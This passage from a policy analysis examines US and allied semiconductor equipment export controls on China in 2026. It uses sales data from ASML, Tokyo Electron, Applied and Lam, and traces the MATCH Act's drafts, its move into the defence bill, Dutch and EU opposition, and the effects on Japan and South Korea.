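Eleven days later, Burnham, by now prime minister, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office says Britain will pursue this "Manchester Compact" when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, independent checks, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and beneficial uses of AI.

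The two governments already agree on some of this in practice. Both want government experts to see powerful models early, and their institutes test models together. Anthropic's promise to tell Washington about serious weaknesses is a form of disclosure, though only to one government. The United States also signed the voluntary declaration in New Delhi, so it might sign a compact that states principles and leaves each country to apply them.

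Independent checks will be harder to agree on. Britain and Japan could not verify anything through an American review based on a secret threshold, and Trump would see a shared international check as the kind of global governance he rejects. The G20 works by consensus, so Washington could keep the compact out of a summit declaration. Britain could still sign it with willing countries, as France did with its declaration in Paris, but without the United States the compact would lack the government with the most power over the leading developers.

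Burnham also has no British AI law to offer as a model. A parliamentary committee asked for one in September, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

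## What trade and production data show about the gaps between US and allied controls

American officials who want allies to copy US equipment controls usually claim that Dutch and Japanese companies are making sales to China that the controls block American companies from making, and that Dutch and Japanese equipment lets China keep making advanced chips. The available figures support the second claim better than the first, mainly because of ASML.

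### Sales to China since 2022

The most detailed evidence comes from *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an investigation published by the House Select Committee on the CCP in October 2025. The committee obtained sales data from the five largest equipment makers, which have 80–85% of the world market. The data cover fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and the first months of 2025, and include each company's top 30 Chinese customers. The five sold $38 billion of equipment and services to China in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. China's share of their revenue rose from about 25% to 39%.

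The table gives three of the companies' revenue from China, with its share of total revenue in brackets. Applied's figures for 2024 and 2025 are from Applied Materials (2025), and its earlier ones are sums of the quarters in OpenCapital's *China — Revenue*. Lam's figures come from a similar OpenCapital page. Its 2026 figure also uses the last quarter's 26% Chinese share from Lam Research (2026) and the revenue totals in Quartr's *Lam Research (LRCX) Q4 2026 earnings summary* (2026). ASML's amounts are estimates, calculated by multiplying its total revenue by China's share.

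| Fiscal year | Applied Materials | Lam Research | ASML |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $7.3bn | $5.4bn | 29% of lithography machines sold |
| 2023 | $7.3bn | $4.5bn (26%) | 44% of lithography machines sold |
| 2024 | $10.1bn (37%) | $6.3bn (42%) | €10.2bn (36%); 59% of lithography machines sold |
| 2025 | $8.5bn (30%) | $6.2bn (34%) | €8.8bn (27%) |
| 2026 | $6.7bn (28%) in nine months | $7.9bn (34%) | €6.8–7.8bn (about 20%), January forecast |

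The committee's figures imply that Tokyo Electron's sales to China were about $5.8 billion in 2024. That was 44% of its revenue, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). Subtracting the other four companies' sales from the $38 billion leaves between $4 billion and $5 billion for KLA. These comparisons are rough because the companies' fiscal years end in different months.

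American companies also sold more to China. Applied and Lam's combined sales there rose about 30% from 2022 to 2024, although the other three companies' combined sales roughly doubled. Applied's Chinese revenue fell to $1.15 billion in the quarter after the October 2022 rules, but a year later it was $3 billion, the highest in the series. This recovery suggests that allied companies were not simply taking over American business.

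A fall in China's share of a company's revenue can also be mistaken for an effect of controls. Applied Materials' results show that China's share fell from 35% to 28% between the July quarters of 2025 and 2026, though revenue from China hardly changed, at about $2.5 billion. The share fell because sales to the rest of the world grew by 39%, largely due to demand for AI chips.

### How much of this was backfilling

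Backfilling can be seen only in sales to buyers that American companies could no longer serve freely. The committee counted sales to Chinese companies that were on a US restriction list at the time of the sale. Between 2022 and 2024, the three American companies' sales to them fell by 56%, from about $1.8 billion to $786 million. ASML's sales to them more than tripled, to $2.98 billion, as did Tokyo Electron's, to $1.23 billion.

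The committee concluded that American controls had created an uneven playing field. That is fair, but most of the allied increase can't be backfilling. ASML's main product is lithography, where no American company competes with it, so an American company could hardly have lost those sales. Tokyo Electron is the better test because it sells etching and deposition machines in competition with Applied and Lam. Even if it took every dollar of its $1.23 billion from them, this would be a small part of the five companies' Chinese revenue:

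$$\frac{\$1.23\ \text{billion}}{\$38\ \text{billion}} \approx 3\%$$

The true figure could be higher, because the count leaves out smaller Japanese and South Korean suppliers and may miss sales to the memory maker CXMT, which BIS restricts through its end-use rules but had not put on the Entity List. It could also be lower, because some of the companies the committee counts as "restricted" are only on an investment blacklist or a Pentagon list of military companies. Neither list bars American companies from selling them equipment.

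BIS also approved many American sales. Between January 2021 and December 2024, one equipment maker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its affiliates. BIS approved 110 and denied 22, and the rest were pending or returned without a decision. It approved 39 of another company's 66 applications. The approvals were probably for older technology, which BIS's policy on SMIC allowed.

Lam's figures suggest that sales sometimes shifted from one Chinese buyer to another while the seller stayed the same. Its sales to companies already on a list fell by about $900 million from 2023 to 2024, while its sales to a wider group, which includes companies that Washington listed only later, rose by $2 billion. The committee suspects that new Chinese companies were buying for the ones on the lists. If so, matching Dutch and Japanese lists would not have fixed this failure of the controls, because the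 buyers were not yet on the American list either.

In December 2024, BIS listed several large customers of all five companies, including SwaySure and SiEn. Dutch and Japanese companies could mostly keep selling to them, which made this a sharper test of whether those companies were eager to backfill. Their sales to listed companies fell slightly in the first months of 2025, though they were still above the 2022 level. Eager backfilling should have made them jump. The committee could not tell whether ASML and Tokyo Electron had become more cautious or were only delivering later in the year. It also notes that the Dutch and Japanese governments restrict some sales according to the buyer, which their published rules don't show.

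### Stockpiling and older chips

Chinese companies also bought so much because they expected more controls and because they were building factories for the older chips that go into cars and appliances.

ASML's orders show the stockpiling most clearly. After the Dutch government restricted the newer immersion machines, Chinese orders for the NXT:2050i and 2100i fell to zero in 2024, while orders for the older 1980i nearly tripled. China bought 26% of the immersion machines that ASML sold in 2022, 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024. Buyers said the 1980i machines were for older chips, but they can also make 7-nanometre chips, though less efficiently.

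Until September 2024, a Chinese company could order the 1980i for an ordinary factory without breaking American or Dutch rules, so both countries' policies had this gap. The sales data do not show which production lines the machines ended up on.

Stockpiling should make sales surge and then slump. Applied's Chinese revenue did fall by 16% in 2025. Lam's barely changed that year, then rose by 27% to a record in 2026, which looks more like lasting demand from new factories. ASML's sales are harder to interpret because its customers wait a long time for machines, so a machine delivered in 2025 may reflect a decision made years earlier. Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026) attributes the recent sales to a backlog. ASML expected China to provide about 25% of its system sales in 2025, but the share was 33%, down from 41% in 2024, according to ICT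 Business' *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026*. ASML's forecast that China will provide 20% of total sales in 2026 matches China's share of the backlog, TrendForce reports, but it could be too low again.

### What the controls cost American suppliers

According to TrendForce, Applied Materials told investors it estimated that trade rules had closed about 10% of the Chinese market to it in fiscal 2024 and more than twice that share in 2025. Its chief executive, Gary Dickerson, complained that foreign competitors could still reach the customers it had lost.

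Suppose that the rules closed 20% of the market in 2025, and that Applied would have done as well there as in the rest of China. Its lost sales would be:

$$\frac{\$8.5\ \text{billion}}{0.8} - \$8.5\ \text{billion} \approx \$2.1\ \text{billion}$$

That is about 7.5% of its revenue for the year, so the complaint is not trivial. But Applied has an interest in making the number look large, and the calculation assumes that Chinese factories would not have switched to local suppliers anyway. The company still had record revenue that year. It also paid $253 million to settle a BIS case over its compliance with export controls, a cost unrelated to allies.

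Equipment makers have played down their need for China when speaking to investors. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said that if China could not expand, "the fabs would be built somewhere else". KLA's chief executive made a similar point in 2022. This argument is strongest when chip demand is high, as it is now. Morningstar's *Applied Materials Sales, Profit Climb on Semiconductor Demand* (2026) reports that Applied's revenue in the latest quarter rose 53% from a year earlier. In a slump, losing Chinese sales would hurt much more, and a Japanese competitor that kept its Chinese customers would have more money for research.

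### How many advanced chips China makes

By 2023, SMIC was using imported equipment to make 7-nanometre chips for Huawei. The House committee accepts that the controls have had some effect, because China's capacity for advanced processors has grown only slightly since 2020. China's share of the world market was in the low single digits in 2025.

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip production in 2025 vary by a factor of four. The committee compares Jeffrey Kessler's maximum of 200,000 chips with two other estimates. Press reports put output at the equivalent of 250,000 Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's most powerful chip at the time. Another analysis projected 800,000 chips, which depended on a stock of high-bandwidth memory that may have reached China in breach of export controls. It projected that output would fall to about 300,000 in 2026 as that stock ran out.

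Even 800,000 would be under 6% of the more than 14 million AI chips that American companies expected to install in the United States that year, and many of the American companies' chips were two to four times as powerful. China was still making advanced chips, but far too few to catch up.

These estimates also complicate the case against ASML. If memory limits production, another lithography machine at SMIC adds few AI chips until China has more memory. But the same equipment makers also supply CXMT, which plans to make high-bandwidth memory in large quantities and which four of the five companies counted among their top Chinese customers. We can't tell from these estimates how much Chinese output would have fallen if allies had matched the American rules in 2022, because the factories already had many of the machines.

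### Would the machines stop without foreign servicing?

Servicing matters so much because of the machines already in China. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese factories to adjust machines and replace parts. Some experts told ChinaTalk that without this support all the machines would be inoperable within a year. Supporters of the MATCH Act make a similar argument. The Vandenberg Coalition's *PRIMER* (2026) refers to hundreds of immersion machines that need "constant servicing", but gives no data on how often they break down.

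The opposing argument is that Chinese factories could hire the engineers themselves, at higher pay, if the foreign companies left. Most of these engineers are Chinese people whom ASML and Tokyo Electron hired locally, or employees of Chinese subcontractors. Parts would be harder to replace. A lithography machine needs a new laser from time to time, usually from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or the Japanese company Gigaphoton. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might supply a replacement, and unofficial suppliers already sell copies of many other parts, but ChinaTalk found that nobody really knows how well this would work.

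Revenue from servicing machines in China is a poor measure of how much Chinese factories depend on allied companies, because a factory can depend completely on a part that costs very little. ChinaTalk puts allied companies' income from this servicing at up to 25% of a company's total. That is much too high for ASML, whose servicing and upgrades worldwide made up 25% of its 2025 revenue (€8.2 billion of €32.7 billion), according to Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary*. ASML's system sales to China were about €8.1 billion. If its total Chinese revenue was €8.8 billion, servicing and upgrades there brought in between €0.5 billion and €1 billion, allowing for rounding.

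The disagreement is really about how often a machine fails in a way that local engineers can't repair. If 5.6% of working machines failed like this each month, half would be gone after a year. If the rate were half that, most would survive:

$$(1 - 0.056)^{12} \approx 0.50 \qquad (1 - 0.028)^{12} \approx 0.71$$

These rates are invented for illustration, but they show how quickly good records would reveal which case is true. After three months, 84 of every 100 machines would still be running in the first case and 92 in the second.

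The following evidence would help to separate the two views:

| Evidence | If foreign servicing is essential | If local support is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Running hours of American machines in advanced factories since October 2022 | A steady decline | A dip, then a recovery |
| Lithography machines with Chinese lasers | Frequent stoppages and more faulty chips | Roughly normal output |
| Prices of unofficial parts after a ban | High for years | Falling as more suppliers enter |

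The American servicing restrictions of October 2022 were a partial test of this. SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips the following year, and Huawei still had a domestic supply in 2025. The prediction that every machine stops within a year is therefore probably wrong for American etching and deposition equipment. However, the factories may have had spare parts in stock or shifted work to Japanese machines that Tokyo Electron still serviced. A ban by all three countries would end that Japanese servicing.

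ASML's licence applications offer another possible test. In 2023 and 2024 the company asked BIS for permission to send items from the United States to SwaySure, SiEn and its Chinese repair subsidiaries. BIS had not approved any of the applications the committee saw. If machines at the SwaySure and SiEn factories kept running normally, ASML could evidently support them from the Netherlands or the factories could manage without the American parts. The committee could not tell whether the machines had kept running normally, because it did not have the factories' maintenance records.

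### Chinese replacements, and the problem of lithography

Chinese equipment suppliers' share of their home market rose from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023, and their share of the world market rose from 1.3% to 3.2%. Most of that period came before the October 2022 rules, which weakens the argument by opponents of tighter controls that such controls push China to build its own equipment. Beijing had also made self-sufficiency a goal in 2015, and China's main chip investment fund has raised about $100 billion in three rounds, the first in 2014.

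The House committee concludes that tighter controls would change little, because Chinese equipment makers may already have as much money as they can use. I think this overlooks how controls help them win customers. A new supplier needs customers who will put up with its first, unreliable machines, and factories have little reason to do so until controls stop them from buying from Lam and leave them no choice. The committee expects the listed factories to turn increasingly to SiCarrier, a state-owned equipment maker in Shenzhen that recently raised $2.8 billion for a quarter of one subsidiary. However, SwaySure belongs to the same city government as SiCarrier and might have bought its machines even without the controls.

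China has gone furthest in replacing foreign chipmaking equipment with its own in etching and deposition. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese etching and deposition machines are at or near the level that advanced chips require, although they may be slower and China could not quickly make enough of them. Lam's record sales in China in 2026 suggest that Chinese machines have not yet displaced American ones on a large scale. A new ban on Tokyo Electron's machines would still probably help Chinese companies more than a ban on ASML's.

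Lithography is different because China has little that could replace ASML's machines. The 2015 plan called for a Chinese immersion machine by 2025 and an EUV machine by 2030. By October 2025 no Chinese company had a commercially viable immersion machine, though a SiCarrier subsidiary was reportedly testing a prototype with SMIC. Optics are a large part of the problem. ASML gets its lenses and mirrors from a single supplier, Carl Zeiss, and has told investors that it effectively could not do business without that supply.

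## April to December 2026: the bill that would make allies match US equipment controls

China has few alternatives to ASML's lithography machines, and for now the Dutch government decides which ones the company may sell there. A bill in the US Congress would let the Dutch keep making those decisions only if they matched US controls. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, on 2 April 2026, with five Republican and five Democratic co-sponsors. By 8 December a softened version was in the text of the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

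### From a list to a licence requirement

Two drafts show how the law is meant to work. The first is the bill as introduced, U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026). The second is a rewrite for the House Foreign Affairs Committee less than three weeks later, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). Both go through the same steps:

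1. American officials list the key equipment and the key factories. Equipment is "key" if no Chinese company makes it in large volumes and at a quality comparable to the market leader's. Components count too, and the substitute names optics, lasers and light sources as candidates. The key factories include Chinese-owned plants that make advanced chips, and the plants of every Chinese company that makes chipmaking equipment.
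2. American diplomats immediately start talks with every friendly country that makes key equipment. They seek a countrywide control on that equipment, and a licence requirement for any goods or servicing going to the key factories.
3. Officials either certify to Congress that all these countries have adopted such controls, or others with "the same practical effect", or send it a list of those that have not.
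4. Without the certification, the US government must impose its own controls on equipment from the countries on the list.
5. If a country complies later, Washington may lift those controls. If the country then weakens its rules, Washington must restore them within 60 days.

American companies would lose sales as well. The US government would have until the certification deadline to make sure that its own countrywide controls cover all key US-made equipment.

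The certification has to cover every supplier country, including those that make only components. Germany would count as a supplier because of Carl Zeiss's optics, so officials could not issue the certification if Japan and the Netherlands complied but Germany did not. The equipment controls would then apply only to exports from Germany, but the licence requirement for servicing would also apply to Japanese and Dutch companies until Washington lifted it for them.

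The US government could extend its jurisdiction in two ways. The first is to claim authority over foreign machines, which both drafts allow if a machine contains any controlled American content or a chip presumably made with American tools. BIS already claimed most of this authority in December 2024 and then exempted exporters in 33 countries. The substitute draft mentions removing such exemptions as one way to carry out the law.

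The other way is to restrict the American parts. ASML builds the light source for its EUV machines in California, for example, and BIS could forbid companies to ship parts from there for use in machines going to China. A Dutch court might reject an American claim over a machine assembled in the Netherlands, but it could do nothing about a part that never left California.

### What the committee changed

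| | As introduced, 2 April | Committee substitute, 20 April |
|---|---|---|
| List of equipment and factories | 60 days after the law takes effect | 90 days |
| Account of the talks to Congress | 90 days | 120 days |
| Certification, or American controls | 150 days | 240 days |
| One possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Review of export applications | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
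| Immersion DUV machines | All | Apparently all |
| Equipment on BIS's less restricted list | All, unless officials remove it | One type of lithography machine |
| Law expires | After five years | After five years |

The substitute gives allies less extra time than the headline figures suggest. With the full extension, the original deadline would have fallen at 240 days, which is where the substitute's deadline starts:

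$$150 + 90 = 240 \qquad 240 + 60 = 300$$

Washington can grant the extension only if an ally is already taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards controls at least as strict as the American ones. An ally that wanted the extra time to debate whether to adopt such controls would not qualify.

The change to the list of factories was probably more important. The original bill covered factories, in China or elsewhere, of any company with a joint venture or research agreement with SMIC, Huawei, the chipmaker Hua Hong or a Chinese equipment maker. Read literally, this could have included a European company's plant in Europe. The substitute dropped the clause and no longer names Huawei or Hua Hong, though their factories would still be covered if they made advanced chips.

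The committee changed little on lithography. The original bill covers all immersion machines "regardless of overlay". Overlay is alignment accuracy, which the Dutch used in 2023 to exempt ASML's older models. The substitute refers to an entry on the American control list and drops one of that entry's technical limits, apparently the one for alignment accuracy. If so, the effect is the same.

### One machine and one service contract

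Suppose the substitute had become law on 1 January 2027. ASML has an order for an NXT:1980i, one of its older immersion machines, from a Chinese-owned factory that makes simple chips for cars. It plans to deliver the machine in November. It also has a contract to service a 1980i that SMIC owns. Under the rules of late 2026, ASML needs Dutch licences for both the delivery and the servicing, but American ones only if it sends goods from the United States.

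By 1 April, American officials publish their list for Congress, including the 1980i. By 1 May, they report on the talks and name the Netherlands if it has not adopted the controls. By 29 August, they must certify that all supplier countries comply, or BIS must act. An extension could delay this until 28 October.

After that, ASML will almost certainly be unable to sell the car-chip factory the machine. If the Dutch government has matched the American policy, it refuses the licence itself. If it hasn't, BIS reviews the application with a presumption of denial. The Dutch choice affects which government refuses the licence, and perhaps whom Beijing blames.

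The rules for the service contract are less clear. The substitute requires a licence for servicing at SMIC, but that clause sets no standard for reviewing applications. Another provision requires officials to certify every year that they apply the same standard to servicing as to exports, which means a presumption of denial. The substitute also requires a licence for servicing machines at the car-chip factory, but sets no default decision. Under the original, officials would have refused servicing at both sites.

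Both drafts define servicing broadly enough to include remote help, training, software updates and advice on adjusting a process, so an ASML engineer could need a licence to explain a fault over the telephone. That definition would close the gap that European law leaves for advice. Neither draft exempts contracts signed before the law takes effect, and the lack of such an exemption caused much anger in the 1982 dispute over the Siberian pipeline.

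The timetable also gives Chinese companies eight months to buy whatever they can, as they did before earlier controls. The substitute sets no temporary limits for the first 240 days, though officials who grant an extension must tell Congress what they have done to prevent stockpiling. ASML's long delivery times would probably limit a rush for new lithography machines. Spare parts are easier to stockpile, and they are what a factory would need most after a ban on servicing.

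### What counts as "the same practical effect"

The head of BIS and the Secretary of State would coordinate with the energy and defence departments to judge whether an ally's controls match US controls. The ally would have no part in the decision. Both drafts also apply a section of the 2018 export-control law that exempts BIS from the usual public consultation and from most court challenges.

Because the test is based on effects, allies would have some freedom in how they write their controls. The Dutch government could keep its country-neutral rule and case-by-case reviews, without naming China or publishing a presumption of denial, as long as it refused the same sales as the United States. But to prove this, it would have to show Washington enough of its licensing decisions, which governments usually keep confidential. The substitute also lets American officials restore their controls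 if an ally weakens its policy through its "licensing administration policies or practices". A few approvals that BIS disliked could be enough, even if Dutch law had not changed.

Allies may not have the legal power to comply, which is a bigger difficulty. The substitute covers every item sent to a key factory that is or could come under American jurisdiction, which might include an ordinary pump with one American chip in its controller. The Netherlands can add machines to its control list fairly quickly, but it can't easily stop the sale of an unlisted pump to SMIC, because EU law gives it little power over unlisted goods or named buyers. Parliaments rarely write and pass a new export-control law in 240 days, and the EU needs longer. Even a Dutch government that wanted to match the American rules might miss the deadline.

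### The case for the bill, and the replies

Supporters mainly argue that controls with gaps do not work. Shepardson and Freifeld quote Baumgartner as saying the law would keep the "world's most advanced microchip manufacturing equipment from being sold to China". ASML's sales of immersion machines to China are good evidence for this argument, because no other company could have supplied them. The argument is weaker for etching and deposition equipment, where Chinese companies have closer substitutes.

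A second argument is fairness. The substitute is meant to "ensure a level global playing field", and American suppliers complain that Japanese and Dutch companies can still sell to customers they have lost. But sales data suggest that the American suppliers have lost little business to Tokyo Electron. They would also gain less from equal rules than they may hope, because the bill would equalize the rules partly by restricting American companies too.

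One clause goes beyond fairness by barring officials from granting an extension in a way that would harm "the technology leadership of United States companies" compared with companies in allied countries. The bill gives the allies' companies no matching protection. In his history of CoCom, Mastanduno found that allies resisted controls when the motive looked commercial, and Dutch officials who suspect such a motive can now cite this clause.

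Supporters can also point out that persuasion has been slow. More than two years after Washington asked allies to limit servicing, the Dutch government had not announced a ban. Allies that refused have so far kept their existing rules, but under the bill American rules would apply if they refused, so they would no longer benefit from delaying.

But the deadline restricts the American negotiators too. They could not accept a Dutch offer to stop servicing SMIC's machines in return for continued sales to ordinary factories, although that deal might slow China's advanced chipmaking more than the present rules do. The substitute requires officials to assess what further incentives allies would need, but it doesn't provide any, such as money for companies that lose sales. And BIS, which has lost experienced negotiators, would have to run technical talks with several governments at once.

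Allies object most strongly on grounds of sovereignty. A supporter of the bill could answer that allies would remain free to write their own rules, and that much of the equipment depends on American technology. Both points are true, but a government that has to reach the same decision as Washington in every important case no longer sets its own policy, even if it writes the rules.

The cost is easier to measure. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. ASML's own forecast implies that it will earn between €6.8 billion and €7.8 billion in China in 2026. At about $1.15 to the euro, the upper figure comes to:

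$$€7.8\ \text{billion} \times 1.15 \approx \$9.0\ \text{billion}$$

The estimate is near the top of the reasonable range because it amounts to nearly all of ASML's sales in China. The actual loss would be smaller if officials left older "dry" DUV machines off the list, or if ASML could sell the machines elsewhere. ASML probably could sell some of them, given the high demand for chips in 2026. Japan's Tokyo Electron depends on China more heavily than ASML does.

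Chinese retaliation is harder to predict. In July, the Chinese government denounced the bill and two related ones as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It responded to past Dutch decisions with measures such as requiring licences for metal exports in 2023 and halting Nexperia's exports, which suggests that it may retaliate again. Chinese rules adopted in 2021 also let the government forbid compliance with foreign laws it considers unjustified, and let Chinese customers sue companies that comply anyway.

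The bill would make this risk worse. The Dutch and Japanese governments are now protected by having country-neutral rules, but that neutrality would no longer be credible once American officials had certified to Congress that both governments refuse the same Chinese orders as BIS.

### Into the defence bill

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year, so members often attach proposals that might not pass on their own. In July, members moved to add three chip measures to the 2027 NDAA. The House passed its version of the bill on 22 July by 216 to 212. The vote is weak evidence of members' views on chips, because most Democrats opposed the bill over the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version a week earlier for the same reason. By mid-October, the Senate version had got no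 further than the armed services committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

The chip measures gained support in the autumn as Congress looked into the Megaspeed case. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last person whose approval they needed, and he gave it on 3 December, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The package consists of:

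- **The AI Overwatch Act**, which would give Congress power over exports of advanced AI chips and ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.
- **The Chip Security Act**, which would require companies to track their chips.
- **The MATCH Act**, the only one of the three aimed mainly at allied governments.

Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would also require licences for remote access to AI chips.

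Senator Jim Banks called the package the most comprehensive export-control legislation in American history, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish report. The package would answer part of the allied complaint about American sales, because Nvidia would have to forgo selling its best chips to China while ASML gave up sales of its machines there. Martin's study of sanctions suggests that this should help. However, the ban on Blackwell chips could end after 18 months, while the MATCH Act would last for five years in both April drafts. Nvidia could also keep applying to sell China the H200, which is one generation older.

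House Republicans released the defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 8 December. It has more than 4,000 pages, with divisions on water projects and forests as well as military spending, so few members are likely to base their vote on its chipmaking equipment provisions. The bill went to the House Rules Committee on 9 December, and as of that day neither chamber had voted on the final text.

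McGuire described the version of the MATCH Act in the released text as softer than the original. Shepardson and Freifeld do not list the changes, and the committee had already softened the original in April, so it is unclear how much the later negotiations softened it further. According to McGuire, the new version would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical advanced tools that can now go to China. That sounds like the second route, through American parts and technology, with a shorter list of equipment than in either April draft. A short list that included immersion lithography and its servicing would still do ASML most of the harm the Dutch government fears.

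### The Dutch campaign

The Dutch government first lobbied in person. By late June, cabinet members had gone to Washington over the bill twice in a short time, and the foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, seemed mainly irritated after meeting his American counterpart, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). The Netherlands joined the Pax Silica coalition on the same trip, but neither April draft of the bill gives members any advantage for belonging to it.

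The language became much harsher in November, as a vote approached:

- **18 November.** The government told POLITICO that the bill's reach over ASML's Chinese sales was unacceptable between partners, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, reports. It objected on grounds of sovereignty and economic risk.
- **26 November.** The cabinet declared that the Netherlands would not let others lay down the law to it, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet over Match Act* (2026). The lower house of parliament called on Congress the same day not to pass the bill "in this form".
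- **2 December.** Prime Minister Rob Jetten, standing beside President Emmanuel Macron in Paris, called the restrictions "extremely unwise", according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'* (2026).
- **3 December.** The lower house wrote directly to members of Congress. Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026) notes that parliaments do not usually contact each other in this way.
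- **4 December.** Jetten announced that the cabinet would send its own letter to Congress, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026).
- **7 December.** Sjoerdsma cut short an official visit to Qatar to spend two days in Washington later that week, according to Darroch (2026), in *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*.

This was a remarkable change for the Dutch government, which had settled these matters privately in 2019 and 2023. Private talks suited it when it was dealing with an administration that could keep a secret and adjust its demands. Congress debates in public, and members who have never negotiated with the Dutch may know little about the controls the Netherlands already has.

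The Dutch also object to less than their rhetoric suggests. Parliament opposed the bill in its present form, and according to Darroch, Sjoerdsma wants to change it. The government has not threatened to drop its existing controls. It could probably accept a law that let the administration settle for partial agreements, or one that covered only the most advanced factories.

On the morning of 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Congress might delay the MATCH Act until the next year. The defence bill released that evening included it. Dutch lobbying may have helped soften the text, but American equipment makers also had reasons to want a milder law, since the April drafts would have cost them Chinese sales.

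If Congress passes the law, the Dutch can still ask the administration not to enforce the controls. BIS has left a rule unenforced before, keeping the Framework for AI Diffusion in the regulations for 18 months without enforcing it. But Congress had not ordered BIS to write that rule. Both April drafts say that officials "shall" act by a fixed date, and would require them to report to Congress every year. ASML might also hesitate to rely on an informal promise, because a later administration could punish sales made in the meantime.

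### Whether the EU could hit back

By the end of November, the European Commission and several of the largest EU countries were backing the Dutch, and the EU was considering retaliation, according to The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026). Two EU laws might apply.

The older EU measure, the Blocking Statute of 1996, forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign laws, makes foreign judgments based on those laws unenforceable in the EU, and lets companies sue to recover their losses. It applies only to laws listed in its annex, such as American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, so the Commission would have to add the MATCH Act.

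The EU's blocking statute fits this case badly. When the EU extended it to cover the American sanctions on Iran in 2018, many large European companies left Iran anyway, because they had more to lose in the United States. ASML would be in a worse position, because European law would forbid it to obey the American controls but couldn't make suppliers in California send it the parts it needs. Companies can ask the Commission for permission to comply with the American rules if refusing would seriously harm them, and ASML would have an excellent case.

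The newer law is the Anti-Coercion Instrument of 2023. It defines economic coercion as using or threatening trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular policy. The MATCH Act comes close to this definition because its April drafts state which policies allied governments should adopt and what will happen if they do not.

The United States would reply that it is protecting its national security. The EU law requires officials to consider whether the other country has a legitimate, internationally recognised concern. The Netherlands has accepted since 2023 that advanced lithography is a security risk, which would help the American case. Officials must also consider whether the other country first made serious, good-faith attempts to settle the matter, and the 240 days of talks would help the United States there.

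The procedure is just about fast enough. The Commission has up to four months to examine a case, and member states then normally have eight weeks to decide whether coercion exists:

$$120 + 56 = 176\ \text{days}$$

If the Commission started when the law took effect, it could have a decision about two months before the substitute's main deadline. It could also start sooner, because a threat is enough to justify starting. After the decision, the EU would have to try to negotiate before it could impose tariffs, limit American companies' access to public contracts, or restrict services and investment.

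The decision needs a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, so Jetten's appearance with Macron mattered more than another Dutch protest would have. Germany has its own reason to help because of Zeiss. Countries without a chip equipment industry may ask why their exporters should risk American tariffs for ASML, especially after the EU accepted a lopsided trade deal in 2025 to limit those tariffs.

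Europe's strongest response would be to restrict ASML's exports to American chip factories, which have no other source of EUV machines. Doing so would also badly damage ASML. The threat might be useful in talks, but only if US officials believed the Dutch government would accept a loss far larger than the one it was trying to prevent.

### Japan and South Korea

Japan would face almost the same choice as the Netherlands. Its present licensing policy would probably be too lenient to pass the test. Not all of Tokyo Electron's Chinese revenue would be at risk, since sales to ordinary factories could continue for equipment that is not on the list. The $1.23 billion it earned in 2024 from companies on American restriction lists is a rough guide to the most exposed part:

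$$\frac{\$1.23\ \text{billion}}{\$5.8\ \text{billion}} \approx 21\%\ \text{of its Chinese sales}$$

Japan has less reason than the Netherlands to oppose the American demand publicly. It relies on the United States for its defence, has no equivalent of the EU to support it, and promised in its 2025 technology agreement to strengthen its "protection measures". If Japan tightened its controls quietly before the deadline, the Netherlands would find it much harder to argue that the demand was unreasonable. But Chinese suppliers could take over some of the sales that Japanese companies gave up, perhaps permanently.

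South Korea has competing interests in the bill. Both April drafts exempt foreign-owned factories in China that already exist when the law takes effect, so Samsung and SK Hynix could keep buying allied equipment for theirs. They would still need yearly permission for American equipment, and the exemption would end for any plant they sold to a Chinese company. New plants would not qualify, which gives the two companies one more reason not to expand in China.

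South Korean equipment makers have less to lose than Japanese ones because they never received the 2024 exemption. If Japan and the Netherlands lost their exemptions, South Korean firms would compete on equal terms. But they could still lose sales of other machines to SMIC and CXMT.

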